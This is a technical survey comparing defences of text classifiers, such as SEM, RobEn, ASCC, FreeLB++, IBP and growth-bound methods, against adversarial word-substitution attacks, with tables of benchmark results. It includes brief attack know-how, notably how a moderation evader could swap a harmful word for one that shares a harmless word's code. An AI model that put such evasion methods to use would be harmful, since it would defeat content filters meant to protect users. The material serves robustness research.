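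Most of the 30 points are due to the perturbation set rather than the encoder. Suppose an attacker may swap "good" for "great" and back. To be right about a review under both wordings, a classifier must give both the same label. No single label fits more than half of the reviews, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 50% for any system, with or without an encoder.

| System | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
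|---|---|---|
| Separate codes, four stars for "good" and five for "great" | 80% | 0% |
| Separate codes, the same label for both words | 50% | 50% |
| Shared code | 50% | 50% |

An encoder with a shared code rules out the system in the top row before anyone has trained a classifier. Whether that is wise depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker reaches a share p of the reviews and always picks the more damaging word, the top-row system is right on 80% × (1 − p) of them, which beats the shared code when p is below 37.5%.

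Merging a rare word lowers the limit very little. If a table gives "magnificent" the code of "great", a classifier can treat every text without "magnificent" exactly as it did before, so the limit falls by at most the share of texts that contain the word. For a word in one review out of 200, that is half a percentage point. But the losses can add up when a table merges thousands of words, and they can be larger for texts that depend on a single word, like some sentence pairs in MNLI.

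The bound on accuracy is not very informative for long texts. Hardly any two full-length reviews share an encoding, even after SEM has merged many of their words, so the bound stays close to 100%. Real classifiers score well below the bound, and a smaller vocabulary can even improve their accuracy by leaving them less to learn. SEM's clusters may therefore discard a lot of information even though accuracy on long reviews drops only slightly.

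### One code for every sense of a word

Words with several senses create some of the most damaging chains. "Substantial" can describe a large sum or a solid building, and each sense has its own synonyms. A table that encodes each word separately has only one entry for "substantial", so it can group the word with the synonyms of one sense and fail to block swaps in the other. It can also merge the two groups, but most words in one are not synonyms of words in the other. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* uses this example to criticise SEM, whose table placed "substantial" in one group and lost its connection to the other.

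Vectors allow degrees of closeness that codes do not. After training with the paper's method, the average distance from "substantial" was 0.0004 to one group of synonyms, 3.85 to the other and 6.69 to an unrelated group. The word therefore kept some connection to both groups of synonyms, but vectors are still limited in how well they can represent a word with two senses. "Substantial" is almost identical to the first group, while its distance from the second is more than half its distance from the unrelated group.

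An encoder could instead identify a word's sense first, then look up the word and sense together. It could give "recommend" the code of "commend" in "I highly recommend it" and the code of "urge" in a travel agent's advice. This would break the chain between "commend" and "urge", which depends on using "recommend" in both senses at once. Jones and colleagues see no basic conflict between context and robust encodings, but describe making such encodings stable as an open technical challenge. The difficulty, as with BITE's tagger, is that an attacker can change the surrounding words that the encoder uses to infer the sense.

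### Synonyms that the encoder does not list

Wang and colleagues took the synonyms for every attack and defence from the same counter-fitted vectors, so their tests of SEM did not include synonyms from an unfamiliar source. Using the same vectors made the comparison between defences fair, as they intended, but it also gave the encoder access to the source of the attacker's words, which a spammer would not provide.

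A few missing synonyms are enough to undo much of the protection. Suppose an attacker can replace 20 words in a text, each with eight substitutes, and the encoder merges seven of the eight with the original word. The encoder blocks 87.5% of single swaps, but each of the 20 words can still take two codes, so the text has 2²⁰ possible encodings, or about a million. That is a tiny fraction of the 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible texts, but merging all eight substitutes would leave a single encoding, and the attacker needs only one that g gets wrong.

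Even a longer synonym list from the same vectors changed SEM's accuracy. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* retested SEM on 1,000 texts per dataset, letting the attacker use the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5. According to the paper, the original experiments used four. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PWWS for both tests, and under particle swarm optimisation for the retest only.

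| Dataset and classifier with SEM | Original test, PWWS | Retest, PWWS | Retest, particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 71.1 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| IMDB, Bi-LSTM | 76.1 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| IMDB, BERT | 89.3 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 52.6 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 57.2 | 57.0 | 55.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 66.8 | 64.6 | 61.9 |

BERT had seemed almost immune on film reviews, but in the retest it lost 17.6 points from its standard accuracy of 89.9%. The paper attributes the lower figures to the longer list. That can't be the only cause, since the results on Yahoo! Answers barely changed. Film reviews are long, so a longer list gives the attacker more chances to find a word in another cluster, which may explain the difference between the datasets. Variation between training runs probably also contributed. On Yelp reviews with five possible labels, which the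 SEM paper did not include, the CNN with SEM fell from 60.1% to 34.9% under PWWS.

SAFER is not the only defence that loses accuracy when the attacker and the defender take their synonyms from different vectors. Li and colleagues also tested DNE and ASCC, which train BERT on points in the region spanned by the vectors of a word and its synonyms. TextBugger is another greedy attack. The accuracies are for AG's News, in per cent:

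| Defence | TextFooler, shared list | TextFooler, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

Under TextFooler, each of the three defences lost more than half of its gain over undefended BERT when the attacker and defender used separate synonym lists, even though the lists overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also occurred in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender's list contained would be a more useful figure, since a defence fails on the synonyms that only the attacker has. Li and colleagues recommend that future tests deny the defender access to the attacker's list, because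 nobody can control which synonyms an attacker uses.

SEM was not among the defences tested, but it would probably lose at least as much as they did. A model trained on the region around a word may also learn to handle nearby synonyms, whereas an encoding table does nothing about two words in different clusters, however close they are.

Recent papers still fix the attacker's list of substitutes in advance. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026), which both aim to certify classifiers, define the permitted substitutes as the k nearest words within a certain distance in a vector space.

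### Inserted, moved and reworded text

SEM and RobEn output one code for each word, so inserting any word adds a code and changes the encoding. A table could delete words such as "really" and "very" wherever they occur, so that inserting them would have no effect. This works for a short list of words that carry little meaning.

An encoder can't protect a classifier against arbitrary insertions and deletions. If an attacker may insert or delete any word, a chain of deletions leads from each text to the empty one, and a chain of insertions leads from there to every other text. An encoder whose output no insertion or deletion can change must therefore give all texts the same encoding. Defences against such edits have to cover only a limited number of them, as certificates based on random deletion do, and accept that some permitted edits will change what the classifier receives.

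Defending against reordering also loses information. With SEM and RobEn, when an attacker moves a word, its code moves too. An encoder could cancel this by sorting the codes alphabetically, but "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" would then have the same encoding. Sorting doesn't help a classifier that averages word vectors, like the simple network of Jia and colleagues, because averaging already ignores word order, and it removes information that other classifiers need if they use word order.

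B(x) can also exclude some changes within a single word. RobEn covers only typos that leave the first and last letters in place, so it covers "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable". Readers will understand the second sentence too, but adding such typos to B(x) would link more short words, such as "was" and the common word "as", and make the clusters larger.

Paraphrase is harder still, because no list of paraphrases exists. Wang and colleagues state that SEM covers only neighbouring texts made by swapping words, not rephrased sentences. "I would happily watch it again" and "it bears repeated viewing" share only the word "it", and no table of single words can give them the same encoding without merging most of the vocabulary. A rewriter might give them the same encoding, but without a guarantee.

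### How many of the substitutes are synonyms

All these tests assume that the altered text still means what the original meant. Chiang and Lee checked this for PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. They examined 4,140 altered news articles that had fooled a BERT classifier and used an automatic tool to decide in which sense each original word occurred. Then they checked whether the substitute was a synonym in that sense. Of 26,600 replaced words:

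| Substitute | Share |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense that the article used | 20.2% |
| Synonym only in some other sense | 75.4% |
| Another form of the same word or a word derived from it | 3.8% |

By this count, only one swap in five was a real synonym substitution. The true share may be somewhat higher, because automatic tools sometimes pick the wrong sense for a word, and a valid swap will then usually count as invalid. Chiang and Lee point out that WordNet is an imperfect standard. They also note the opposite problem, that a listed synonym may still sound wrong in context.

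Attacks that take their substitutes from BERT did no better. BERT's top 30 predictions for a word contained on average 0.08 synonyms in the right sense when the word was hidden from the model, and 0.14 when it was visible. Both lists occasionally included antonyms.

Attacks usually filter their candidates before using them. One common filter discards words whose vectors are too far from the original. Chiang and Lee measured how well this separates synonyms in the right sense from other substitutes, using a score (the area under the precision-recall curve) that is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a random one:

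| Type of substitute to filter out | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym in some other sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

SEM's radius δ filters the same vector space in the same way, so the table also shows what its clusters can exclude. A radius can exclude antonyms and completely unrelated words, but it can hardly separate the senses of a word, and a tighter radius tends to favour inflected forms over true synonyms. The high scores for random words also cast some doubt on Chiang and Lee's description of most near neighbours as unrelated. These neighbours are closer to the word in this vector space than arbitrary vocabulary is, so "loosely related" may describe many of them better.

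Another filter uses a neural network to turn the sentences before and after the swap into vectors and compares them, but it proved nearly useless. Replacing up to ten words with random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or below. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.84 in their benchmark, and *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) treats the same kind of similarity score as an important indicator of an altered text's quality. A grammar checker did not help much either. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, and the checker reported 0.97 errors.

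Chiang and Lee conclude that the texts these attacks produce are unsuitable for measuring how vulnerable a model is. This is a serious objection to the claim that models fail on true synonyms. PWWS fooled the classifier on 57.25% of the test articles, but an attacker who kept to the right sense of each word could not have made most of its swaps. Chiang and Lee leave open whether enough damaging texts would remain if attacks used only valid substitutes.

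The conclusion is too strong for a filter that faces real attackers. A robustness test requires only that the correct label stay the same, which is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, the volunteers' answers mostly still matched the original label, even though the attack took its words from counter-fitted vectors. Spammers can also use substitutes that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms, as long as their readers understand the offer.

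To withstand attacks that make invalid swaps between loosely related words, SEM has to merge those words too. Its results under attack therefore partly measure how well its synonym list matches the attack's list, and its clusters protect against many swaps that no careful writer would make. If attacks used only synonyms in the right sense, much smaller clusters would be enough, and fewer words would link one group of synonyms to another. But an encoder with smaller clusters would do worse against the existing attacks, so the usual tests would rank it below SEM.

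### The precedent of rounding pixels

Researchers had already tried encoding defences on images. Thermometer encoding, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues introduced in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of binary digits, one for each of several thresholds. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 1110000000. The encoding stays the same between thresholds and jumps when the brightness crosses one.

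Such jumps obstruct attacks that follow a gradient. Between thresholds the encoding is flat, so its gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the pixel. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this by running the real encoder but computing the gradient as if each jump were a gentle slope. Their attack found damaging images that earlier attacks had missed. Against it, a network with thermometer encoding was no more robust than an ordinary one, and a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training did worse than one with adversarial training alone.

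The chain argument shows why no choice of thresholds could have removed them all. Digital images usually have 256 levels of brightness. If an attacker may change a pixel by up to eight levels, the chain 0, 8, 16, …, 248, 255 connects black to white, and every other level lies within eight of some member. An encoder unaffected by such changes must therefore give all 256 levels the same code, which makes every image blank. Any useful encoder has boundaries between codes, and an attacker can move nearby pixels across them.

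How much this matters depends on how close the pixel values are to the rounding threshold. Chen, Wu and colleagues studied the question in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). As Jones and colleagues summarise it, rounding pixels allowed an exact calculation of robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the approach worked poorly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In a scanned digit, most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With rounding at 0.5, a pixel of 0.1 or 0.9 keeps the same code after a change of 0.3 in either direction. Photographs contain many shades in between, and a small change is enough to give a pixel of 0.45 a different code.

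Text is like the digits in some ways and the photographs in others. Many words have no listed synonym, and many long words share no typo with any other word. The graph of permitted swaps therefore splits into separate groups, so an encoder can be exactly stable without merging the whole vocabulary. But words of praise and short words such as "at" have neighbours in every direction, like the middle greys of a photograph. RobEn's exact robust accuracy depends on the number of permitted forms being finite, an advantage that images lack in practice.

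Hiding gradients matters less for text, because attacks such as PWWS and TextFooler use only the classifier's scores. Random substitution distorts those scores, unlike a fixed encoding table, and has misdirected text attacks much as thermometer encoding misdirected attacks on images.

### Ignoring a change that matters

Robustness tests check for input changes that alter a classifier's label when they shouldn't. A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its label when the correct one has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed this for image networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They could alter the content that determined the class of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*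 that training a model to resist small changes had made it less sensitive to those that changed the correct class. They made small changes to images that led people to assign a different class, but that provably left the certified models' labels the same.

Suppose two texts x and x* have different correct labels but the same encoding, E(x*) = E(x). The classifier g gives both the same label, so it is wrong about at least one of them, and training g cannot correct this. The proof that harmless changes to a text leave the output the same also covers changes that alter the correct label, as long as the encoding stays the same.

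Robust accuracy does not measure this error. It scores the prediction for any x* in B(x) against the label of x, so it counts the mistake as a success, as in the example of Tom and Tim. In the star-rating example, a system that ignores the difference between "good" and "great" can have the best possible robust accuracy and still misclassify half of the reviews.

Someone who knows the clusters can exploit them. One set of counter-fitted vectors placed "breakfast" and "dinner" too close together. If an encoding table merged the two words, a restaurant's system for sorting requests by meal could not distinguish "a table for breakfast" from "a table for dinner". In moderation, a writer could look for a harmful word that shares its code with a harmless and much more common one. The classifier would have learned from the common word to accept the code, so the harmful word would pass without the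 writer having to search for substitutions that fool the classifier.

A developer can look for such cases in advance, because the table lists every merged pair. One simple check is to count how often each word in a cluster occurs with each label in the training data, and to flag clusters whose members have different most common labels. This would flag "good" and "great" when the labels are star ratings, but not when they are only positive and negative. The check misses pairs whose difference matters only in combination with other words, and it is unreliable for rare words because they have too few examples. Splitting a flagged cluster also lets the attacker swap words between its parts again, and a table adjusted to one task's labels can no longer be shared across all tasks.

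## Encoders compared with robustness trained into the weights

A table of codes shared across tasks cannot merge "good" and "great" for one task and keep them apart for another. Robust training instead leaves the text as it is and adjusts the classifier's weights until harmless word swaps no longer change its label, so harmless swaps can be defined separately for each task.

### The same label without the same encoding

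An encoder that blocks every permitted alteration satisfies

E(x′) = E(x) for every x′ in B(x)

whereas a robust classifier only has to satisfy

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x)

Two texts with the same encoding always get the same label, but a classifier can also give the same label to texts whose encodings differ. A simple classifier might score each word, add up the scores and call a review positive if the total is above zero, with "good" scoring +1 and "decent" scoring −0.5.

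| Review | Score of the other words | Total with "good" | Total with "decent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a wonderful script and a ___ cast | +3 | +4, positive | +2.5, positive |
| ___ but far too long | −0.8 | +0.2, positive | −1.3, negative |

The swap does not change the label of the longer review, where other praise outweighs it, but it does change the label of the shorter one. An encoding table has to merge the two words in both reviews or in neither.

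If an encoder E gives two texts different encodings, some classifier g can give them different labels. Requiring equal encodings therefore means requiring equal labels from every possible g. As a result, one encoder can protect many tasks, but it may give up more accuracy than any single task requires. The combined system g(E(x)) is itself a classifier, so the best robust accuracy possible without an encoder is at least as high as with one. Training may still fail to find a classifier that good, or to prove how robust it is.

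Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tested full invariance on IMDB by giving all words connected by permitted swaps the same code. Standard and robust accuracy were both 71.3%. Their own trained defence, ASCC, had a standard accuracy of 82.5% and an accuracy of 79.0% under the genetic attack. These results show that ASCC has higher standard accuracy but only suggest that it is more robust, because 79.0% is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, while the 71.3% is exact.

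Chains of synonyms constrain a robust classifier too. If no permitted swap could change its label, all texts connected by a chain of swaps would have the same label. But robust accuracy is measured only on the task's texts. A trained classifier can place its boundary where few real texts lie, and in a different place for each task. SEM and RobEn, by contrast, place the gaps between their clusters without using the labels.

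### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst alteration of each training text:

min_θ Σᵢ max L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ), with the maximum over x′ in B(xᵢ)

The inner maximum is hard to compute because B(x) is too large to search. Adding a batch of altered texts to the training set, as in the weak version of adversarial training that SEM outperformed, approximates the maximum only once, for weights that then change. ATFL, a version that combines the fast gradient projection method with matched scores, attacks the current weights throughout training. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* reports that training with such fast attacks still takes dozens of times longer than ordinary training.

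Another kind of adversarial training changes the word vectors instead of the words. At each training step, the program adds a small change, δ, to the text's word vectors, adjusts δ several times to raise the loss, and then updates the weights. This requires no synonym list because the changed vectors need not match real words. Li and colleagues found that developers had kept δ too small. On AG's News, raising the limit on δ's length from 0.01 to 1 increased the accuracy of one such method, FreeLB, from 30.5% to 45.8% under the TextFooler attack. Accuracy on unattacked text fell by half a percentage point.

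Their variant, FreeLB++, removes the limit and takes more steps. If each step has length a, t steps can move δ by at most t × a, so more steps let the search reach further. On AG's News, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps and then declined, perhaps because the altered vectors no longer resembled the original text.

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared FreeLB++ with ten existing defences of BERT. These are some of their results, in per cent, with separate synonym lists for attacker and defender:

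| Defence | AG's News, standard | AG's News, TextFooler | AG's News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, standard | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Added altered texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
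| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |

FreeLB++ had the highest standard accuracy in the table on both datasets, so making a model robust does not always reduce its accuracy on unaltered text. It was also the most robust of these defences in three of the four attack columns. But TextFooler still succeeded on more than half of the IMDB reviews, although it could change only 10% of the words in a review and make a limited number of queries. The benchmark included neither SEM nor RobEn.

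### Training over the region between synonyms

DNE and ASCC also alter vectors, but they use a synonym list to decide where the altered vectors may lie. Suppose a word and its permitted substitutes have the vectors v₁, …, v_T. All the mixtures

v̂ = w₁v₁ + … + w_T v_T, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_T = 1

form the convex hull of these vectors, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all. For three synonyms it is a triangle. A program can move through this region by following a gradient, which it cannot do in a list of separate words.

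ASCC, short for Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination, repeats three steps for each batch of texts:

1. Take ten gradient steps that change the weights w of each word's mixture so as to raise the loss.
2. During this search, penalise mixtures that spread their weight over many words.
3. Update the classifier and the word vectors to lower the loss on the result, and to keep the prediction close to the one for the unaltered text.

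The penalty is the entropy −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ, which is zero when a single word has all the weight. The penalty matters because an attacker can submit only real words, not a point halfway between two of them. A CNN trained with ASCC kept 61.6% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS without the penalty, and 75.7% with the penalty at its chosen strength.

Training on the worst word combinations a search can find also makes a model more robust than training on random ones. Dong and colleagues estimate that an IMDB review has 6¹⁰⁸ possible word combinations on average, so random training examples cover almost none of them. Under the genetic attack, a model trained with ASCC, which uses such a search, was 46 percentage points more accurate on IMDB than one trained on random combinations. On SNLI, whose short sentence pairs have far fewer combinations, the difference was 7.8 points.

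*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) introduces DNE, which starts its search from random mixtures whose weights add up to one and are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Dong and colleagues argue that this search may drift towards mixtures unlike any real word. DNE also combines several randomly altered copies of a text for each prediction. Its developers tested it on four kinds of network, from simple sums of word vectors to attention models, but only against PWWS and the genetic attack.

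In tests by Dong and colleagues, ASCC raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its standard accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. The version that Li and colleagues trained had a standard accuracy of 87.8% but little robustness to substitutes from another list.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a calculation that covers all alterations instead of searching for a bad one. It encloses the vectors of a word and its substitutes in a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. In a one-layer example, three interchangeable words each have a vector (v₁, v₂), and the network classifies a text as positive if 2v₁ − v₂ is above zero.

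| Word | v₁ | v₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| decent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fine | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three scores are positive. The smallest box around the words has v₁ between 1 and 2 and v₂ between 1 and 3. To find the lowest score in the box, IBP takes the low end of a coordinate with a positive weight and the high end of one with a negative weight:

lowest score = 2 × 1 − 3 = −1
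highest score = 2 × 2 − 1 = 3

The interval includes negative scores, so IBP cannot certify the prediction, although no permitted word would change it. The score of −1 comes from the corner (1, 3), where there is no word. In the convex hull that ASCC uses, the scores range from 1 to 2, because the score of a mixture of words is a weighted average of their scores.

IBP training adjusts the weights until the bounds are good enough. If it changes the weight of v₂ from −1 to −0.5, the lowest score becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the highest 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The prediction is now certified against every swap in the example, but for all texts the network makes less use of whatever v₂ measures.

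In a deeper network, each layer's output interval becomes the next layer's input box, so the unused space accumulates. Dong and colleagues note that this space can grow with the network's depth, and exponentially with the number of coordinates. This helps explain why IBP has low standard accuracy and has been difficult to apply to BERT. Unlike adversarial training, however, IBP can guarantee that no search within B(x), however strong, will break a certified prediction.

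### Bounding how fast the output can change

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, from 2025, limits how strongly each output of a network responds to each input number. A growth bound matrix (GBM) is a table M in which

M_ij ≥ |∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| for every permitted input x

where Fᵢ is the i-th output and xⱼ the j-th input number. If an alteration changes the inputs by δ, then

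|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ|

Training minimises a weighted sum of the usual loss and all the entries of M. This makes the network less sensitive in every direction, so the method needs no synonym list.

Suppose an output has the bounds M = (2, 0.5) and a swap changes the two inputs by 0.1 and −0.4. The output can then change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If another class's output has the same bounds, the correct class needs a lead of more than 0.8 to be safe.

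*S-GBT*, from 2026, adds a penalty on curvature, meaning how quickly the sensitivities themselves change. Its table T bounds the second derivatives, and the paper's guarantee becomes

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ T_ijk |δⱼ| |δₖ|

The extra term can only loosen the certificate, although the paper presents the result as tighter. M already bounds the sensitivity at every permitted input, so the shorter formula holds without T. If every entry of T is 1, the limit in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.525. A second-order bound could be tighter if it used the actual sensitivities at x instead of M. Penalising curvature may still help as a training method, but experiments would have to test this.

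The headline figures in the two papers, 84.3% on IMDB for GBM and 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers for S-GBT, are accuracies under a particle swarm optimisation (PSO) attack. Both papers call these figures certified, but they are not certified accuracies in the usual sense. For LSTMs, both papers compute the bounds for only the last step in each reading direction. A certificate for a whole text would also have to track a change in an earlier word through all the later steps and the final layer.

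### SEM in the recent comparisons

Both growth-bound papers compare their methods with SEM, IBP, ATFL and ASCC on CNNs and Bi-LSTMs, attacking 1,000 texts per dataset with PWWS, the genetic attack and PSO. The table gives standard accuracy followed by the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks, in per cent. It also includes Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), the defence from *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* that pulls the vectors of synonyms together.

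| Defence | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, Bi-LSTM | Yahoo! Answers, CNN | Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 → 0.6 | 89.1 → 0.2 | 72.6 → 4.9 | 74.7 → 6.5 |
| SEM | 87.6 → 61.5 | 86.8 → 61.9 | 70.1 → 51.9 | 72.3 → 55.4 |
| IBP | 81.7 → 75.9 | 77.6 → 67.5 | 63.1 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 47.0 |
| ATFL | 85.0 → 63.6 | 85.1 → 72.2 | 72.5 → 62.5 | 73.6 → 60.3 |
| ASCC | 84.8 → 74.0 | 84.3 → 74.2 | 69.0 → 58.4 | 70.7 → 61.7 |
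| FTML | 88.1 → 81.1 | 87.2 → 78.8 | 69.4 → 65.0 | 71.4 → 67.8 |
| GBM | 90.2 → 76.3 | 89.6 → 76.8 | 72.8 → 66.1 | 73.0 → 67.0 |
| S-GBT, as reported | 79.4 → 80.3 | 88.4 → 85.6 | 63.3 → 88.6 | 66.4 → 87.5 |
| S-GBT, share of all texts | 79.4 → 63.8 | 88.4 → 75.7 | 63.3 → 56.1 | 66.4 → 58.1 |

Among the six defences in the S-GBT paper, SEM had the lowest accuracy under attack in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset, network and attack. In the other three, all for the Bi-LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, it was fifth, ahead of IBP. Its standard accuracy was second or third highest in every setting. SEM thus loses little accuracy on unaltered text but leaves attackers many damaging word swaps.

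S-GBT's reported figures are not comparable with the rest. Its evaluation attacks only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so a CNN with a standard accuracy of 63.3% can have a reported accuracy of 88.6% under attack. The last row shows each figure multiplied by the standard accuracy, which approximates the share of all texts labelled correctly under attack. By this measure, S-GBT still beats SEM. If GBM's figures count all texts, as its paper's description suggests, S-GBT falls behind GBM in all twelve combinations, and its claimed gain of 23.4 points over GBM becomes a loss of about ten.

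Both growth-bound papers repeat exactly the FTML paper's 2022 numbers for the undefended networks, IBP, ATFL, SEM and ASCC, so the three papers together count as only one test of SEM. That test is not independent, because three of SEM's four developers wrote the FTML paper. Dong and colleagues independently tested full merging, but that is a different encoder.

Copying the figures is also a problem because the attacks may have used different substitutes. The FTML paper uses the eight nearest words within 0.5 in the counter-fitted vectors for every attack. The GBM paper states that PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, the genetic attack from counter-fitted vectors, and PSO from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. For the copied defences, the results under PWWS and PSO never differ by more than two points. For GBM on IMDB they differ by about eight points, which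 would make sense if PSO had a different and less damaging list. If the substitutes did differ, SEM faced attacks based on its own source of synonyms and still came last.

On Yelp reviews with five possible labels, the other defences in the FTML paper beat SEM by at least six points under each of the three attacks. SEM's standard accuracy was only about three points below the undefended networks'. Its clusters evidently kept most of the information the task needs, so its main weakness was that attacks could swap a word for one in another cluster, rather than that it merged words within clusters.

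Sampling error on 1,000 texts is about three percentage points, so the results separate SEM from FTML but not from every rival. The use of small networks is a greater limitation. In the 2022 tests, BERT with SEM kept about ten points more accuracy on IMDB under PWWS than the CNN with SEM, while ASCC lowered BERT's standard accuracy far more than it lowered that of the small networks in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Neither growth-bound paper tests SEM on BERT or a larger model. GBM kept 90.6% accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews under TextFooler with word vectors from BERT. But its developers froze the layer that supplied those vectors, so the training apparently made only the network after that layer less sensitive.

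### Word vectors as a softer encoder

FTML sits between an encoder and a robust classifier. For each word w, with synonyms S(w) and a random set N of other words, it adds this term to the usual loss:

average of d(w, w′) over S(w) − average of min(d(w, w̃), α) over N + α

Here d is the distance between two vectors, w′ is a synonym and w̃ is one of the random words. If the distance between two synonyms reached zero, the rest of the network would receive the same input for both, as if they shared a code. FTML usually leaves some distance between synonyms, and the label loss can keep them from moving closer when that would harm the task. In the table, FTML's lowest accuracy under attack was 12 to 20 points above SEM's, although both defences use the same source of synonyms.

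Robust word vectors can also protect new classifiers. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from a network trained with ASCC, froze them and trained new networks on top in the ordinary way. On IMDB, an LSTM with these vectors had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for one with GloVe vectors. Without an attack, the figures were 84.1% and 88.5%. Much of the protection therefore came from the layer that turns words into numbers, where an encoder also acts. But ASCC needs labels to train its vectors, whereas SEM can build its table without them.

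### What an encoder changes in the model

Although the encoder is a separate component, SEM and RobEn both retrain the classifier on encoded text. Their results therefore reflect the new weights as well as the encoded input.

A fair test of the encoder alone would put it in front of a classifier trained on ordinary text, then attack the combination. SEM would probably lose less accuracy than RobEn, since its codes are usually words related to the originals, but the published results for the two methods do not show how much either would lose. Typo correctors, rewriters and Unicode normalisation have passed tests in front of classifiers that were already trained, but they are designed to restore readable text, and only normalisation guarantees a single encoding.

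For a new task, training the classifier to work with an encoder adds almost no work, because the developer has to train a classifier anyway. For a system already in use, the developer has to train and check the classifier again, as with robust training. A large model available only through a provider's interface may not allow either kind of training.

### Costs of training, use and repair

| Defence | Training for each task | Needs the attacker's substitutes in advance | Extra work per prediction |
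|---|---|---|---|
| SEM, RobEn | ordinary training on encoded text | yes, as a synonym list or typo rules | one lookup per word |
| ATFL | an attack on the current weights | yes | none |
| FreeLB++ | many gradient steps per text | no | none |
| ASCC | ten gradient steps per batch to find bad mixtures | yes | none |
| DNE | a search among random mixtures | yes | several runs of the classifier |
| IBP | bounds for every layer | yes | none, unless the user wants a certificate |
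| GBM, S-GBT | bounds on the network's sensitivity | no | none |

Training times depend heavily on the network. On IMDB, a Bi-LSTM took 4 minutes 53 seconds per pass through the data with IBP and 25 seconds with GBM, according to the GBM paper. A CNN took 5 seconds with IBP and 2 seconds with GBM. Dong and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to train each IMDB model with ASCC on a single older graphics card. These times are modest for small networks, but the training must be repeated for every task and every new version of the model.

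Encoders are much easier to inspect, since a developer can check the table to see whether it covers a reported swap. The weights of a robust classifier contain no such list, so the developer has to test the swap in many sentences, because it may change the prediction in some but not in others. If the network is small enough, the developer can compute a robustness certificate instead.

An encoder can also be easier to repair. If spammers start using a new word for "cheap", the developer can add it to the table with the code of "cheap". The classifier already knows that code, so it needs no retraining, and every other text keeps its encoding. Merging two common words that already have their own codes is a bigger change because the classifier has learned to treat them differently, so it requires at least new tests and probably retraining. With ATFL, ASCC or IBP, even a rare new word requires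 further training.

### Combining the two

RSE, by Wang and Wang, already combines an encoder with robust training, because its classifier trains on random neighbours of each text. But Dong and colleagues found training on random neighbours far less effective than training on neighbours chosen to mislead the classifier. This suggests that much of RSE's accuracy under attack comes from the random substitution at prediction time, which also disrupts the attacker's search, though the two groups' experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

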